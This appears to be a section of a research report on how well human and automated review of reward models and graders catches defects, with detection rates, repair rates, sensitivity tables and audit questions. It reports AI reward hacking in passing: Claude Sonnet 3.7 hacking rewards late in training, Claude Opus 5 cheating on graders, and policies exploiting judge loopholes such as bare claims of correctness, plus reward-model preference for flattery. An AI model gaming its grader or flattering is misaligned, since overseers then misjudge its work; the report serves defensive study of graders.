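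SWE-Bench Pro had 247 tasks with a faulty grading setup or environment and 212 with a faulty description or tests. That ratio is close to the 30 to 25 in the table, which gives those two shares some support relative to each other. The benchmark has no learned scorer, so it provides no evidence about the other 45%.

The 60% rate for grader code is the earlier planning figure for two readers who tend to miss the same hard errors. The low rate of 40% is close to the share of defects one inspection finds in the laboratory, though Wagner's pooled mean is 34%.

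The high rate assumes that an AI agent also reviews the code. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 1,000 known bugs in open-source projects, 500 that human reviewers had caught before the code was merged and 500 that they had missed. The researchers chose this even split, so it does not measure how often people catch bugs. The best agent found 64.2% of the bugs that people had missed. At that rate, two readers and an agent would catch 86% of the errors in grader code. But agents did up to 25.5% worse on a company's private code, so 80% is a safer figure for the high rate.

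The rate for requirements is the only one that comes from human review of graders. A single SWE-bench reviewer caught an estimated 49% to 59% of flawed tasks. This estimate uses 50%, near the bottom of that range, because those reviewers had a specific question to answer about each task. The low rate of 25% allows for requirements that nobody wrote down. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, examined 57 defective programs that three families of AI auditor had all passed. In 44 of them, the specification did not settle what the program should do. Rubric reviewers often face the same problem. The high rate of 70% allows for help from software. According to *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), an automated audit exactly matched 83.3% of the revisions that experts had made independently to one benchmark.

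The share of surface biases that review catches depends on whether the team runs tests or relies on its reviewers' taste. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models' preferences with the majority vote of three people. The models and people disagreed on more than half of the pairs that tested vagueness or jargon and about 15% of those that tested list formatting, and they preferred flattering answers at similar rates. Reviewers who rely on taste may therefore notice a preference for jargon but overlook one for flattery. If paired tests cover half of the surface biases and catch 70% of those, and reading answers catches 10% of the rest, review catches 40% in total. If the team only reads answers, the estimate is 10%.

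The low rate for unlisted correlations applies to a review before training. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, checked 174,760 responses from an untrained policy for 14 known ways of fooling an AI judge and found 19 examples. Someone who read 300 of those responses would have had a 3% chance of seeing one. Outputs from later in training reveal more, but sometimes inconveniently late. Anthropic did not detect Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to hack its rewards until late in training. The central rate of 10% assumes that someone compares checkpoints, and the 30% rate assumes that they also run a good automated search.

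### From defects found to defects removed

If the team removes 80% of the defects it finds, it removes 34% of all defects, and 66 out of 100 remain at release. It removes 19% at the low detection rate and 51% at the high one. The 80% figure is a judgement, and most published repair results are worse.

In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), AI models repaired test-based graders. Before the repairs, Claude Opus 5 could cheat on 295 tasks. Afterwards, all three of its attempts to cheat failed on 201 of them (68.1%). Three failed attempts don't prove that a task is safe, so the true repair rate could be lower. The procedure checked each patch by reviewing it, replaying known good solutions and having a model solve the task afresh. In a version with a single round of repair, honest attempts passed 93.8% of the time with these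 checks and 83.0% without them.

Missing rubric items are also hard to repair automatically. In *RubricCraft* (2026), repair based on attempts by three model families raised coverage of a benchmark's required fixes from 38.5% to only 48.6% on the tasks it changed.

Learned biases are harder still. When Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained a reward model on pairs that penalised five biases, the average gap between the model's and people's preference for biased answers fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points, but the model's overall disagreement with human majorities fell only from 39.4% to 32.5%. Fein and colleagues reduced length, hedging and position biases by removing a direction from the model's internal state, but sycophancy was harder to reduce this way.

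A team could therefore use separate repair rates, such as 90% for code, 80% for requirements and 50% for the two learned classes. Review would then remove 32% of the defects, almost the same as before, because most of the defects it finds are in code and requirements. Repairs also add defects. If 7% of repairs add one, as Jones reports for ordinary software, 42 repairs would add about three.

### Which inputs matter most

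The table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their central values. When the share of unlisted correlations changes, the other three shares shrink or grow in proportion.

| Input | Range tried | Share of all defects removed |
|---|---|---|
| Detection of code errors | 40% to 80% | 29% to 39% |
| Detection of requirement defects | 25% to 70% | 29% to 38% |
| Detection of surface biases | 20% to 65% | 30% to 39% |
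| Detection of unlisted correlations | 2% to 30% | 33% to 37% |
| Share of defects that are unlisted correlations | 50% to 5% | 39% at the 5% end, 24% at the 50% end |
| Repair rate | 50% to 90% | 21% to 38% |

The repair rate and the share of defects that are unlisted correlations affect the estimate more than any detection rate does. A team can measure and improve its repair rate. Nobody knows the share of unlisted correlations, and finding few of them in review doesn't show that few exist.

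The four detection rates can instead vary independently, each following a triangular distribution that peaks at its central rate, as in the simulation by Briand and colleagues. About nine in ten results then fall between 36% and 50%. This range is narrow because high draws offset low ones, but several rates could be wrong in the same direction. Hurried reviewers would catch fewer defects in every class, and if rates from code inspection are too high for reward models, several inputs are too high together. Reporting the range from 24% to 64% better reflects this uncertainty.

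### Replacing borrowed rates with the team's own

Once the team has planted defects in its own grader, it should give the results more weight than the rates in the first table. A simple way is to treat each starting rate *r* as if it came from *k* earlier planted defects. If reviewers find *x* of *n* new ones, the updated rate is

$$\frac{k\,r + x}{k + n}$$

The example below uses *k* = 10, a small number that reflects how uncertain the starting rates are.

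| Class of defect | Starting rate | Planted | Found | Updated rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in grader code and configuration | 60% | 20 | 9 | 50% |
| Wrong or missing requirements | 50% | 20 | 8 | 43% |
| Known surface biases | 40% | 20 | 12 | 53% |
| Unlisted correlations | 10% | 5 | 0 | 7% |

The forecast falls only from 42.5% to 40.5%, but the team has learned that its code readers catch fewer defects than expected and its bias tests catch more. If the readers had found 45 of 100 planted code errors, the updated rate for code would be 46%, and the borrowed 60% would have little effect on it.

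Planting defects works in rubrics as well as in code. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) planted known defects in expert-written rubrics and identified each type from measurements of the rubric alone. It planted only one type at a time, whereas real rubrics can have several overlapping defects.

Planted defects can be easier or harder to find than real ones. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code and asked them to check that an AI critic sometimes missed each one. These bugs were harder for people to catch than natural bugs, and more severe on average. However, a person had already caught the natural bugs used for comparison, so they were probably easier to catch than most. The team should record how it made its planted defects and shouldn't treat the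 updated rate as exact.

The team should also measure how many defects its whole group of reviewers catches together. One reading by Dong's main AI auditor caught 10.7% of defective programs. Eight readings would catch 60% if they were independent, but the actual eight caught 30.0% and also flagged 16.0% of correct programs.

The rule for what counts as a flag has to stay fixed too. When only findings serious enough to block the code counted, eight readings by another model in that study caught about 4% of the defective programs and flagged 3.3% of the correct ones. When any finding counted, they caught 59.1% and flagged 34.0%.

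### An average rate is not an assurance

A team can use the average detection rate of 42.5% to compare review plans and budget for repairs, but it gives very little assurance that the worst defects are gone. If the grader has five severe defects and the review has an independent 42.5% chance of catching each, the chance of catching all five is 0.425⁵, or about 1.4%. At a 90% detection rate, that chance rises to 59%, and raising it to 95% requires a detection rate of 99%.

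This estimate assumes that reviewers catch each defect independently of the others. If the same insight would expose all five, the chance of catching them all is higher, but it can't exceed 42.5% or the detection rate for the hardest of the five. If one is an unlisted correlation with a 10% detection rate, the chance of catching all five is at most 10%.

Severe defects may not be easier to catch. In the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, human reviewers did worse than the agents on severe bugs and better on maintainability. A detection rate based on minor findings could therefore overstate the share of severe defects the same people catch.

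Severity also depends on whether training will exploit the defect, which a simple count of defects doesn't show. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of experiments on faulty graders, reports that random errors often just slow learning or lower the final result, but errors that let a policy get wrong answers accepted whenever it wants lead to a plateau or a collapse.

Lyu and colleagues ranked such loopholes before training by multiplying how often the starting policy produced each pattern by how often the judge wrongly accepted it. In each of 12 runs where a policy exploited a loophole, the first one exploited had the highest product. The judge's error rate alone identified it in only 6. They had first fine-tuned the policy to produce the patterns more often, so the test covers loopholes a policy can already reach.

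Suppose a judge accepts a bare claim of correctness 90% of the time and a vague explanation 30% of the time, and the policy produces a bare claim in 0.1% of its responses and a vague explanation in 2%. With 256 responses per training step, the policy receives about 0.2 undeserved rewards per step for bare claims and about 1.5 for vague explanations. The team should therefore fix the judge's handling of vague explanations first, even though the judge accepts bare claims three times as often. The team should take its sample from hard prompts, since exploitation in these experiments occurred only on those prompts.

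### Which inspection practices carry over

Fagan scheduled every inspection before testing, which does not suit a reward model. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained a medical model with a weak grader, the model's score on an outside benchmark rose until step 200, then lost a quarter of that gain by step 450. Reviewers who stopped at step 200 would have seen only improvement.

Reading speeds from code inspection are hard to apply to a reward model because lines are a poor unit even for code. *Inspection and Test Process Integration Based on Explicit Test Prioritization Strategies* (2013) reports about 630 lines an hour, but that count included blank lines and comments, and checklists directed the inspectors to certain parts of the code.

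| Inspection practice | Does it transfer? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Separate reading before any meeting | Yes | Merged lists keep findings that a meeting might drop |
| Someone other than the author checks each repair | Yes | Repairs to graders also fail or reject correct work |
| A record of defects found later | Yes | Without it, nobody can calculate a detection rate |
| Random order and short sessions | Yes, with untested limits | Reviewers still read text on a screen and compare it with an intention |
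| Checklists | With changes | Each question needs a paired test, and no list covers unlisted correlations |
| Different roles for different readers | With changes | At least one reader should not share the labellers' preferences |
| Comparison with a specification | With changes | The team has to write down the requirements first |
| Planted defects | With changes | A learned bias has to enter through training data |
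| Capture-recapture | With changes | It needs about four readers and careful matching of similar biases |
| Repeat inspection if over 5% has changed | With changes | Retraining changes nearly every weight, so the repeat is always due |
| Limits in lines per hour | Only for grader code | Scored pairs vary too much in length |
| Paraphrasing every line aloud | Only for code and rubrics | Nobody can paraphrase numerical weights |
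| One inspection, before testing | No | Some defects show only after a policy exploits them |
| Published detection rates as a forecast for learned biases | No | They come from code with a specification |

### Questions to ask about a claimed review

A developer who says that people reviewed a reward model before deployment should be able to answer these questions.

1. What did the reviewers read?
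2. Did anyone examine a policy trained against the final version, and from which points in training?
3. Which questions did the reviewers have to answer? In *Claw-Eval* (2026), two auditors judged whether each sampled rubric matched the intended capability, covered the main conditions for success, and relied on evidence the grader could actually see.
4. How many people read each part separately, and had any of them labelled the training data?
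5. How many defects did they find in each class, and what counted as one defect?
6. How many planted defects did the same people find, out of how many, and how often did they flag sound material?
7. Who could dismiss a flag, and what evidence did they need?
8. How many repairs passed a test that the old version failed, and did known good work still earn full credit?
9. What has the developer found since the review that was already there at the time?
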